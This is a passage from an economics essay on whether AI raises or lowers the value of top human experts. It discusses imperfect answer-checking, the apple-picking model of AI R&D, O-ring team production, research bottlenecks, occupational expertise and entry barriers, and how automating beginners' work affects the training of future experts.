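The weakest solver loses the most from the imperfect check. With a perfect check, it could match the expert in 92 attempts, but with this one it can't get past 17 percent, however many attempts it makes. To reach 60 percent, it would need a check that passes no more than about one wrong answer in 150. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reached the same conclusion for programs checked by imperfect tests. They found that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they also counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of attempts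 was often below ten.

Stronger solvers gain a little less from this than the table suggests, because their mistakes can be harder to spot. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models, 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed basic tests, compared with 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o.

When answers can't be checked, a common fallback is to choose the most frequent one. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 problems. The correct answer appeared at least once for 88 percent of the problems, but it was the most common answer for only 45 percent. For the other problems, more attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer is chosen.

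Asking more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers Iyengar examined convinced at least six of eight AI judges, and using the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change improved results by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

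Checking can even do harm when there is only one attempt. An AI agent solved 32.5 percent of a set of software problems when it submitted its first attempt unchecked. When an AI reviewer had to approve the attempt first, the rate fell to 25.1 percent, because the reviewer rejected some correct solutions and the agent had nothing else to submit. A false rejection costs little if another attempt will follow, but in a one-shot problem it can turn a success into a failure. (It can still be worth it where a bad attempt is worse than none, as in surgery.)

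*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, makes the same distinction. It concludes that producing ideas is the hard part where an easy, exact check exists, and that elsewhere the limiting step is establishing which ideas are correct, new and worth pursuing. Adamczewski and Bloom could use Lean, a proof checker that accepts only complete formal proofs. They contrast this with another project, First Proof, in which thirty expert referees had to review 39 written proofs.

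If only experts can check the answers, checking repeated attempts uses up the time those attempts were supposed to save. Suppose an expert needs an eight-hour day for an attempt that succeeds 60 percent of the time, or about 13 hours per correct answer. If the expert instead checks answers from a solver that is right 1 percent of the time, finding a correct one takes 100 checks on average, which saves time only if each check takes less than eight minutes. For a solver that is right 30 percent of the time, the limit is four hours. An automatic filter that removed 90 percent of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones would raise the eight-minute limit to more than an hour. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that tries to remove invalid mathematical solutions while keeping the valid ones for experts to read.

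Such a system would move experts from solving to checking, but they may not earn a rent on the checking. Many people who could never have found a proof can follow one, so the next-best checker is often closer to the top expert than the next-best solver is. Once there is a complete formal proof, people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Only some of the recent AI results in mathematics have reached that stage. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate.

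### Picking the low apples first

So far, each problem has stood on its own. In research, people and machines often search the same stock of possible discoveries, and whatever one of them finds is no longer there for the other. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to picking apples. Both authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In their model, a human can reach every apple on the tree, while an AI agent works faster for the same money but can reach only a share λ of the apples, the low ones. If xₕ and xₐ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and rₕ and rₐ are the rates at which that spending finds apples, the share of apples remaining is

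λe^(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−rₕxₕ).

The first term covers the low apples, which humans and the agent can both pick. The second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick, so the agent's chance of success on them is zero. The whole expression is the retry formula in continuous form, with effort in place of separate attempts.

Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as humans for the same money. With $1 million, humans alone would find 63 percent of all apples (rₕ = 1 per million dollars). Agents start far ahead but slow down as the low apples run out, and humans given the same budget overtake them at about $916,000.

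A research manager who can use both should begin with agents and switch to humans once another dollar buys equally many apples from either. That happens when spending on agents reaches

(1/rₐ) ln[λ(rₐ − rₕ)/((1 − λ)rₕ)],

provided that agents are the better buy at the start (λrₐ > rₕ). In the example, the switch comes at about $260,000, when agents have picked 56 percent of the apples. All further money goes to humans.

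The example also shows why two agent runs are not worth two humans. A second run costing $260,000 would find only 4 percent of the original apples, because the first has already taken most of what agents can reach. Humans with the same budget would find 10 percent after that first agent run. Starting from an untouched tree, humans would find 23 percent with the first $260,000 and 18 percent with the second. One can therefore learn little from an agent's output about its worth as a replacement for a person without knowing whether another agent has already searched the same tree.

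In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty judged from a loose reading of the evidence that agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but then stopped making progress. In one of their examples, an agent working for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by around 11 percent. Each test took only about five minutes, so a success rate of 3 percent was enough. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, a new method devised by people cut the time by 21 percent, while two patches from AI systems cut it by about 1 percent each. Agents have improved since then. In the model, that means a higher λ and another round of quick gains.

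### What is left for the human

The apple-picking model poses a problem for the claim that automation makes top experts more valuable. In the model, apples represent discoveries, and an hour of human work finds a fixed fraction of the remaining apples. If agents clear 60 percent of them, the human's next hour yields 60 percent fewer than before, even though only humans can reach the apples that are left. If pay follows the marginal product and the price of a discovery stays the same, hourly pay also falls by 60 percent.

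This holds even if the remaining discoveries are more valuable. Suppose a low apple is worth 1 and a high apple is worth 10. Before the agents arrived, a human who found one apple an hour collected an average of 4.6 an hour, since 60 percent of the apples were low and 40 percent were high. Once the low apples are gone, the human collects only 4 an hour, because the high ones take as long to find as before.

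The result depends on undirected search, in which people spend as much time on empty branches as on full ones. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their attention, but are unsure how much this would change the result. If the human knows which branches the agents have cleared and searches only the rest, the yield rises from 4 to 10, more than double the original 4.6. This gain disappears if high apples take more than about 2.2 times as long to find. The agents raise the value of the human's hour by showing which branches to skip, so there is also no gain if the human could already tell high branches from low ones and was going straight to the valuable apples.

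How far anyone can direct a search depends on the field. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* distinguishes fields where each trial is an independent draw from those with a deeper structure, where earlier results help predict distant ones. Breeding plants by replanting the best of the last crop is an example of the first, and predicting how proteins fold is one of the second. In the first kind of field, skill hardly matters and the number of trials decides the outcome. In the second, good judgement about where to look matters a great deal, but Cunningham expects AI to be most useful there too. An expert's judgement therefore keeps its value only as long as it is better than AI's.

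The result also changes when new problems keep arriving. Suppose 100 new cases arrive each day, 60 easy ones worth 1 each and 40 hard ones worth 10 each. Every case takes an expert the same amount of time, nobody can tell easy cases from hard ones in advance, and any case left at the end of the day goes elsewhere. Experts with time for 20 cases used to solve 12 easy and 8 hard ones, worth 92. If AI takes the easy cases, they solve 20 hard ones, worth 200. As with the forty-hour week, this works only while there are enough hard cases to fill the experts' time. Experts with time for 60 cases would run out of work after 40.

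Medicine resembles this flow, since new patients keep arriving however many doctors have already diagnosed. Mathematics is closer to the apple tree because, as djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it. But one discovery can make others possible, which Cunningham and Shetty mention but leave out of their model. Suppose again that every apple is worth the same and that agents have cleared 60 percent of the tree. If each human discovery then put another 1.5 apples within the agents' reach, and agents picked them at almost no cost, an hour of human searching would add as much as it did before the agents came.

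## What does the best expert add to a team that includes AI?

Scientists, surgeons and lawyers usually work on their hardest cases with other people. How much a team would lose without its best member depends on who else could replace that person and on how the members' efforts combine. Adding AI to the team changes both the available substitutes for the expert and the work done around the expert, so the same AI can raise the expert's value in one kind of team and lower it in another.

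### Adding up, taking the best and multiplying

Suppose an expert and a colleague handle separate cases, so their output adds up. The expert completes 90 cases a month and the colleague completes 60. If an AI joins them and completes another 70, the total rises from 150 to 220, and the expert still contributes 90. But the expert's lead over the next-best solver drops from 30 cases to 20. If another copy of the AI costs no more than another colleague, the expert's rent shrinks too.

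In a best-shot team, everyone works on the same problems and the team uses the best answer, as when several doctors each propose a diagnosis for a puzzling patient. Suppose the expert solves 90 of 100 problems and the colleagues solve 60 of those 90, so the expert's unique contribution is the other 30. The team then adds an AI that solves 70 of the expert's 90, including all 60 that the colleagues solve. The team still solves 90, but the expert's unique contribution falls to 20, though the expert is as necessary for each of those 20 as before.

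That loss of ten problems may be small in money. If the ten are worth $1,000 each and the remaining 20 are worth $10,000 each, the expert's unique contribution falls from $210,000 to $200,000. The team could also take on more work, and with 150 problems of the same mix, the expert would again solve 30 that nobody else could. But an expert who sees only the problems the others have failed on would need 45 attempts to solve those 30, compared with 40 without the AI, so an hour of the expert's time would still produce a little less.

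The expert's unique contribution also depends on which 70 problems the AI solves. It stays at 30 if they are the colleagues' 60 and the ten that no one could solve, but drops to zero if they include all 30 that only the expert could solve. An AI's average score is therefore a poor guide to how it affects what the best person adds to the team.

In O-ring production, by contrast, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product requires two tasks, and an expert does one at quality 0.9 while a colleague does the other at 0.6, the product is worth 54 percent of a flawless one. If the colleague did both, it would be worth 36 percent,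 so the expert adds 18 percentage points.

Now the AI takes over the colleague's task at quality 0.7. The product is worth 63 percent with the expert and 42 percent if the colleague stands in for the expert, so the expert adds 21 points. But if the AI can also do the expert's task at 0.7, the product would be worth 49 percent without the expert, so the expert adds only 14 points.

| How efforts combine | Team's result, before and after AI | What the expert adds, before and after AI |
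|---|---|---|
| They add up | 150 → 220 | 90 → 90 |
| The best attempt counts | 90 → 90 | 30 → 20 |
| They multiply, AI can do only the colleague's task | 54 → 63 | 18 → 21 |
| They multiply, AI can do either task | 54 → 63 | 18 → 14 |

Autor used the O-ring idea in 2015 to argue that automation helps the people who remain. He wrote that productivity gains in some tasks "almost necessarily increase the economic value of the remaining tasks" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). His claim holds in the third row of the table but not in the fourth, where the AI is also a passable substitute for the expert.

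### Why a mediocre machine can raise a worker's output

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the same multiplication to the tasks within one person's job. Suppose a worker splits one unit of time evenly between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the time spent on it. Output is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine then takes over one task at quality 0.5, the same as the worker's. The worker spends the whole unit of time on the other task, and output doubles to 0.5. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

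Even a machine that does its task worse than the worker did can be an improvement. In Imas's version of the model, a worker spreads time evenly over *n* tasks and achieves quality *s* on each. If machines take over *k* of them at quality *q*, output rises as long as

*q* > *s* × (1 − *k*/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

In a job with two tasks, a machine that takes over one needs only half the worker's original quality. In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one needs only 39 percent, but machines that take over nine need 77 percent, because only one task is left to benefit from the freed time.

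A machine can raise the expert's output without widening the expert's lead over other people. Suppose the next-best worker achieves 80% of the expert's quality in the same time. Without the machine, the expert produces 0.25 and the other worker 0.16. With a machine of quality 0.5, they produce 0.5 and 0.4. The absolute gap widens slightly, from 0.09 to 0.10, but the expert's percentage lead falls from 56% to 25% because their difference in skill now affects one task instead of compounding over two. If the machine's quality is between 0.25 and 0.45, the expert produces more than before but the absolute gap narrows.

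### From the first machine to the last human task

Firms may automate in jumps even if machines improve gradually. Gans and Goldfarb show that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so automating several tasks together can be profitable even when automating any one of them alone is not.

Suppose a job has three tasks, a flawless product is worth $1,000, and a machine costs $130 per task. A worker who divides one unit of time equally among the tasks achieves a quality of one-third on each, and the product is worth $37. One machine with a quality of 0.6 raises the product's value to $150, but this leaves the firm $20 after the machine's cost, less than the $37 it earns without machines. Two machines raise the value to $360 and leave $100. The firm will therefore install either two machines or none, and it switches to two when machine quality reaches about 0.55. A single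 machine would not pay for itself until quality reached 0.67.

What the firm would pay the worker depends on what it could earn without one.

| Machine quality | Tasks done by machines | Value left after paying for machines | Most the firm would pay the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $37 | $37 |
| 0.6 | 2 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.7 | 2 | $230 | $230 |
| 0.8 | 2 | $380 | $258 |
| 0.9 | 2 | $550 | $211 |
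| 1.0 | 2 | $740 | $130 |

The most the worker could be paid peaks at about $274, when machine quality is 0.73. Above that quality, the firm could profitably use machines for all three tasks, so the worker can no longer claim everything left after the firm pays for the other two machines. The worker's share then shrinks even as the product's value keeps rising. Once the machine is as good as the worker, the firm would pay the worker at most the $130 that a third machine costs, or nothing if machines become free.

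Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation as long as the human task remains a bottleneck that machines cannot relieve at a reasonable price. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many people will lose their jobs. Imas adds that jobs can still disappear if demand is inelastic.

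Firms also have more reason to automate the last task than any earlier one. In Imas's example, a firm can spend $10 million to automate one task in a job. It still needs the worker if 19 other human tasks remain, but it saves the entire wage if none do. A reader of the essay summed up the outlook for office workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". In the three-task example, possible pay starts to fall at exactly the quality at which running the job without a person first breaks even, but it then falls gradually.

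A similar split can appear across a whole economy. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows in a model that total labour income can collapse as automation nears completion, because few human jobs are left, while average pay in those jobs holds up or even grows without limit. So the last human experts in a field could be highly paid even if the field's total pay to people were almost nothing.

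### Strong and weak members of research teams

Data can partly settle which of these models fits real teams. Economists can place them all on one scale with an average that has an adjustable exponent, θ. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, which fits teams whose efforts add up. As θ rises without limit, it approaches the best member's score, which fits a best-shot team. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, in which qualities multiply, and at θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends even more on the weakest member.

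Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reports that θ appeared to be negative in all of them and close to −1 in the median field. A negative θ means that a team's output depends more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones.

Suppose two people contribute 90 and 10. The harmonic mean of their contributions is 18, far below the ordinary average of 50. Raising the stronger contribution to 100 increases the harmonic mean by 0.2, while raising the weaker one to 20 increases it by almost 15. A brilliant scientist working with a poor statistician therefore adds little by improving. If AI lifts the statistician's contribution to 90, the same improvement by the scientist adds 4.7, about 26 times as much.

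This is some of the best evidence for the claim that AI makes top experts more valuable by improving the work around them, but it has two weaknesses. As Jones notes, the estimates come from differences between people, not machines. Scientists also choose their collaborators, so strong researchers may save their best ideas for strong partners, which would make weak partners look more harmful than they are.

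### When research has bottlenecks

Jones applies the same average to the tasks that make up research. Machines already do some of these tasks, and he puts their share of research spending at about a third. With θ = −1, making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would multiply the rate of progress by only 2.25. If AI can improve only half of those tasks, because the rest need equipment such as centrifuges and telescopes, the factor is 1.44.

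Taking over human tasks matters far more. If infinitely capable machines also did a quarter of what human researchers now do, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and if they did 90 percent, up to 225 times. As a rough check on how strong bottlenecks are, Jones points out that his computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much.

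A laboratory that spends its budget well gets as much progress from its last dollar on people as from its last dollar on machines. Jones assumes fixed wages, so the progress from one more hour of human research rises by the same factor as progress per dollar, whether that factor is 1.44 or 225.

But these hours don't have to come from a top expert. Jones assumes that all research labour is equally productive at every task, so in his model everyone who can do the remaining work becomes more productive. If the remaining work is recruiting patients for a trial, many people may be able to do it, and competition among them would keep their pay down. If the bottleneck is a particle accelerator, its owner has the scarce resource.

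Jones expects AI to speed up progress most in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. Top experts in those fields stand to gain the most from each additional task that AI takes over, but they are also the most likely to see AI take over all of their tasks. In drug development, experiments may limit progress however much AI speeds up the thinking.

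### What collaborators lose when a star dies

If weak members hold teams back, losing a star might do little harm to colleagues. Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) tested this in *Superstar Extinction* by studying the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They followed the stars' co-authors at American medical schools, about 47 per star, and compared them with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died.

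The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Across 47 people, the loss equals the output of two to four typical collaborators, on top of whatever the star would have published alone. The decline became statistically significant only after three or four years, which Azoulay and colleagues think may be the time it takes to use up the star's last insights.

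Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. If they had instead missed the star's skills on ongoing projects, close and recent collaborators should have suffered most, but the differences were small and statistically insignificant. It also made little difference whether the star had links to the committees that award grants, although the study could not rule out some other kinds of influence, such as over journal editors. Output fell 12 percent among co-authors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's, and co-authors of heavily cited stars lost more than those of other stars.

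These results are compatible with Ahmadpoor and Jones's. A weak contribution can ruin one paper, and a good idea from a star can still improve dozens of others that the star didn't co-write. Such ideas are closer to the best-shot case, since everyone in a field can use the best one available. Colleagues would lose less when a star leaves if an AI's ideas were almost as good as the star's, and more if the AI only carried ideas out faster. The deaths in the study took place between 1979 and 2003, so they show how much a source of ideas can be worth but not whether AI can replace it.

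Azoulay and colleagues also suspect that the scientific labour market does not fully reward stars for the help they give others. AI could therefore change what a star is worth to colleagues without changing the star's salary much.

When a star scientist dies, science as a whole may lose less than the star's collaborators do. A follow-up, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that outsiders publish more in a field after its star dies, and suggests that they had been reluctant to challenge the star. *Two sides of the same coin* found a similar pattern in patent data, where teams with a star inventor produced inventions with more technological impact but less novelty. The patent result is only a correlation, but in both cases measuring what the star adds would miss what others might have tried instead.

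### Specialists and coordinators

Some people add little of their own but make everyone else more productive. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, compare such people with specialists in a small invented economy of six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing; six writers, with the reverse scores; and two coordinators, who score 1 at both but are very good at helping people work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in coding and writing. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before its members get in each other's way.

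A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a balanced team of both reaches 5. Each coder earns 1.49 times the cost of running one copy of an AI when there are no writers, and 4.13 times that cost when there are, even though the coder's skill is unchanged. Imas and colleagues call such combinations of skills mosaic intelligence. They allow a human team to outperform an AI that beats each member tested individually.

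| | Pay of specialists | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at coding and writing but coordinates no better than before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

When the average AI arrives, everyone keeps a job and human teams remain more productive than teams of AIs. Pay falls because anyone can run more copies of the AI, which makes what specialists contribute less scarce and lowers the price of the product from 0.3 to about 0.2. Specialists still contribute as much as before, and their pay buys about as much of the product as it did.

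Once AI is better than every human at both tasks, coordinators out-earn specialists, because each coordinator now raises the output of very capable machines. But coordinators have become more valuable only relative to specialists. Their pay has fallen by 80 percent since before AI, while specialists' pay has fallen by 91 percent. Imas and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts, and the exact figures depend on the numbers they chose.

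The coordinators' advantage lasts only while AI agents are poor at working together. There is some evidence that they still are. In September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs at the frontier to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents working for longer. In the model, the ranking reverses again if AI coordinates better than any human but is not better than the best people at every task. A giant AI firm then takes over the largest market, and some of the coordinators lose their jobs, while all the specialists still find work in a smaller market.

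## Does automation make qualified experts scarcer or more common?

Ide and Talamàs, like Gans and Goldfarb, take the number of people who can do expert work as given. But automation can raise that number by taking over the parts of a job that require training, so that more people can do the rest, and it may lower the number by doing the work that beginners used to learn on. Either change affects how close the next-best solver is to the top expert, so it can change the top expert's rent even when that expert's own work stays the same.

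### Two kinds of clerk

In the late 1970s, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both spent much of their time on routine work that computers later took over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows that the two occupations then fared differently, although a forecast based on how many of their tasks a computer could do would have been the same for both.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
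|---|---|---|
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Computers took over accounting clerks' simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that require specialised knowledge. For inventory clerks, computers took over the tasks that needed the most training, such as working out prices, and left them with counting, stocking and weighing. More people could do that work, so the occupation grew and its pay fell.

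Accounting clerks' pay rose 39 percent, but average pay across all occupations also rose, by about a quarter. Because there were fewer accounting clerks, their combined hourly pay was roughly 5 percent lower in 2018 than in 1980. The combined pay of inventory clerks more than doubled, although each earned less.

### Expertise as a barrier to entry

Autor and Thompson explain the contrast with a model in which an occupation is a bundle of tasks that one person has to perform. As in Ide and Talamàs's main model, people can do every task up to their own level of expertise but none above it. Some tasks are generic: anyone can do them, but machines cannot. Machines take over the other tasks one by one, starting with those that require the least expertise.

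Suppose a job consists of some generic work and three tasks that require expertise of 20, 50 and 80. Only people with expertise of 80 or above can take the job. If machines take over the tasks at 20 and 50, workers have more time for the rest and produce more, but the job still requires expertise of 80. If machines also take over the task at 80, anyone can do the generic work that remains, so more people enter and pay falls to the level of unskilled work.

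Autor and Thompson prove that pay in every occupation rises with each advance in automation until machines can do the occupation's hardest task, and then drops abruptly. The rise depends on their assumption that demand is elastic, meaning that buyers spend more on an occupation's output as it becomes cheaper.

Autor and Thompson describe automating a job's easier tasks as shrinking the qualified workforce, but in their model this is true only in a relative sense. Anyone who could already do the hardest task still qualifies. Employment in the occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up to everyone. The loss of half a million accounting clerks therefore needs another explanation. Employers may have added harder tasks to the job, which would exclude some people. Or each clerk's output may have grown faster than the demand for bookkeeping, which Autor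 and Thompson accept as a plausible alternative.

### Measuring expertise by rare words

Autor and Thompson tested the model on the 303 occupations whose expertise they had measured by vocabulary. They started with a guide to how often English words appear in educational texts. A word counts as expert if it is rare and used mostly in a few subjects. "Luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, journalism and medicine, which lowers its score.

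Autor and Thompson measure a task's expertise by averaging the scores of the words in its official description, and an occupation's expertise by averaging across its tasks. To find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained, they compared government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to match tasks by meaning because the two sets are worded differently.

The scores predict pay fairly well. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the scale paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018. Among occupations of the same broad type with similar schooling, the difference was about 7 percent in 1980 and 13 percent in 2018.

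Some scores are odd, however. Dental assistants score well above financial managers, who earn more than twice as much. The descriptions of managers' work use many vague phrases, such as "improve efficiency", and among managers higher scores go with slightly lower pay. The measure is therefore least reliable for a group that includes many of the highest earners.

### What happened when easy tasks disappeared

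Autor and Thompson then compared changes in expertise with changes in pay and employment within 12 broad groups of occupations between 1980 and 2018. They separated the effect of tasks becoming harder or easier from the effect of the number of tasks rising or falling.

| Change over a decade | Predicted effect on pay | Predicted effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise of tasks rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
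| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Pay tends to rise both when work gets harder and when there is more of it, but employment tends to fall in the first case and rise in the second. If expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations purely because easier tasks disappear, the estimates imply that pay rises by about 1.5 percent and employment falls by about 7 percent.

Removing easy tasks raises pay by making the average task harder, but lowers it by leaving fewer tasks. File clerks lost about 13 percent of their 1977 tasks, including punching data onto cards. Those tasks required far less expertise than the rest of the job, so losing them raised the occupation's average expertise by 0.23 standard deviations. Autor and Thompson estimate that this increase adds about 3.4 percent to pay and that having fewer tasks subtracts about 3.0 percent, though the second estimate is imprecise. Automating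 easy work therefore raises pay noticeably only if that work is much easier than the rest of the job.

These correlations could have other causes, such as trade or a change in fashion, which might alter both an occupation's tasks and its pay. So Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if its only change had been losing all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in that year and two-thirds of those that later disappeared. Pay grew by about 5 percent more per decade in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise of one standard deviation, and predicted losses reduced pay by a similar amount.

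The result for employment is weaker. Across all the occupations, predicted expertise gains had no clear relationship with employment. A strong negative relationship appears only when Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations where employment collapsed, including telephone operators. Those exclusions matter for a forecast about AI because the model assumes that every job contains some work that machines cannot do, and these four occupations suggest what happens when little such work is left.

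### Why occupational averages say little about the top 1 percent

In this model, everyone who meets a job's requirements does it equally well. The best surgeon and a barely qualified one would produce and earn the same, so the model has no top experts within an occupation.

The data have the same limit, because they record each occupation's average pay. Suppose 99 lawyers earn $50 an hour and the best one earns $200. If the 99 later earn $55 and the best earns $150, average pay has risen by about 9 percent, but the best lawyer earns a quarter less and the gap between their pay and the others' has shrunk by more than a third.

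Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If half of an occupation's workers earn $10 an hour and half earn $20, the average is $15. If half of the lower-paid workers leave, the average rises to $16.67. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from real increases in pay for comparable workers, but their estimates were too imprecise to do so.

The historical evidence therefore supports the idea that automating easier tasks raises pay in ordinary occupations, provided the remaining work requires training. It doesn't show whether automation also widens the pay gap between the best person in such an occupation and the second-best.

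### How many more people could qualify with AI?

Generative AI can also reduce the expertise a person needs to do a hard task, an effect that Autor and Thompson's model does not include. A paralegal, for instance, might draft documents that used to require a lawyer.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, estimated how many more workers could qualify for each occupation with AI. They had language models rate the expertise required for 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations, then rate it again assuming the worker has a capable AI assistant. They also estimated which tasks AI could take over entirely. They used these results to calculate a new entry requirement for each occupation and the number of additional workers who would meet it. They separately estimated how much time AI would save the people doing the job.

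Pay then depends on a race between productivity and the number of new entrants. In a standard model where demand for an occupation's work has a constant elasticity σ, pay changes by roughly

(1 − 1/σ) × productivity gain − (1/σ) × growth in the number of workers.

With an elasticity of 2, pay rises by about 5 percent if productivity grows by 20 percent and the number of workers grows by 10 percent. If the number of workers grows by 30 percent instead, pay falls by about 5 percent.

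Hosseini and Lichtinger predict that AI will widen pay gaps between occupations overall, with effects that differ by pay level. In low-paid occupations, AI saves little time, but pay rises somewhat as workers leave for better jobs that have become easier to enter. Upper-middle occupations become much more productive, but competition from newcomers removes part of the benefit. In the most expert occupations, pay rises sharply because AI saves a lot of time and few new people qualify, since hardly anyone was close to meeting the original requirement.

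They built a second model in which moving between occupations takes time. A nurse can retrain as a doctor much faster than as a lawyer, for example. In this model, AI shortens retraining, and that alone reduces pay inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run. About 80 percent of that reduction happens within nine years.

These predictions support the claim that AI leaves the most expert occupations scarce, but the evidence for them is indirect. A language model's judgement of how much easier AI would make a task is hard to check. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite one encouraging result from Klein Teeselink and Carey, who studied job advertisements in 39 countries after ChatGPT's release. Advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where automation lowered it.

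A few entrants can also greatly increase the supply of experts in a small field. If AI enables another 200 people to do work that only 100 could do before, the supply triples, but the change is too small to see in national employment data. Even data on 923 occupations are too broad to capture it, since an occupation such as surgeon includes many specialties that only a few people have mastered.

### Where the next experts learn

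Lower entry requirements can increase the supply of experts fairly soon, but automation could also reduce it later. Beginners learn on easier cases, so firms that give those cases to AI may train fewer people who could later handle the hard ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that by June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work.

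*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how such a change could affect later generations. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words, so novices have to learn it by working alongside them. A novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert who taught them.

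Each expert needs machines and several novices to do the routine work. There are not enough novices for every expert, so only the better experts employ any. These experts each pass their methods on to several successors, while the methods of the weakest experts die out. This is the source of economic growth in the model.

The growth rate depends on how many novices each active expert employs and on how common exceptional skill is. Suppose skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which the share of experts above a given level *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). If there are as many novices as experts and each active expert employs *n* novices, only the top 1/*n* of experts employ any. The least skilled member of that group is *n*^(1/α) times as skilled as the least skilled expert overall. Since the next generation learns only from this group, skill grows by the same factor.

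With α = 3 and eight novices per active expert, skill doubles every generation, or grows about 2.3 percent a year if a generation lasts 30 years. If machines take over some of the novices' tasks and each expert needs only six novices, growth falls to 2.0 percent a year. After one generation, skill is about 9 percent lower than it would have been without the machines, which would cancel an immediate output gain of up to 10 percent from them.

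This can happen even if entry-level employment doesn't fall. In the example, each top expert lets two novices go, and those novices find work with weaker experts who previously had no novices. All the novices still have jobs and learn, but some learn from worse teachers. Six people instead of eight now acquire each top expert's knowledge, so the next generation has fewer people at that level, and each of them is harder to replace.

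### Why firms may automate too much beginners' work

In Ide's model, novices pay for a place with a top expert by accepting lower wages. The wage can't fall below zero, because novices have no savings and nobody will lend them the money. Lenders refuse because they can't repossess what a person has learned.

Suppose training and supervising an unpaid novice costs an expert $30,000 more than having a machine do the novice's work. Suppose also that the training would add $200,000 to the novice's later earnings. If the novice paid the expert, say, $50,000 for the training, both would be better off than if the expert used the machine. But the novice doesn't have $50,000, so the expert chooses the machine. The expert saves $30,000 and the novice loses $200,000, for a combined loss of $170,000.

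For this reason, Ide finds that competitive markets can automate too much entry-level work. Novices have only their labour to offer the best experts, and machines make that labour less valuable. Output rises when firms adopt the machines, but the total income of present and future generations, with later income discounted, can fall. Ide suggests that the long hours and limited places for junior staff at leading professional firms reflect the same constraint.

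Automation can also make qualified experts more common. If machines reduce the time needed to supervise each project, an expert can run more projects at once. An expert who needs six novices per project instead of eight, but can run one and a half times as many projects, employs nine novices for every eight before. The best methods then spread faster. New kinds of work that require novices have a similar effect.

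In June 2026, Ide judged that the early evidence on generative AI fitted displacement better than expansion. That evidence covers how many young people have jobs, but the model depends on whom they work with. On that point, Ide cites only anecdotal reports that some graduates are moving to mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

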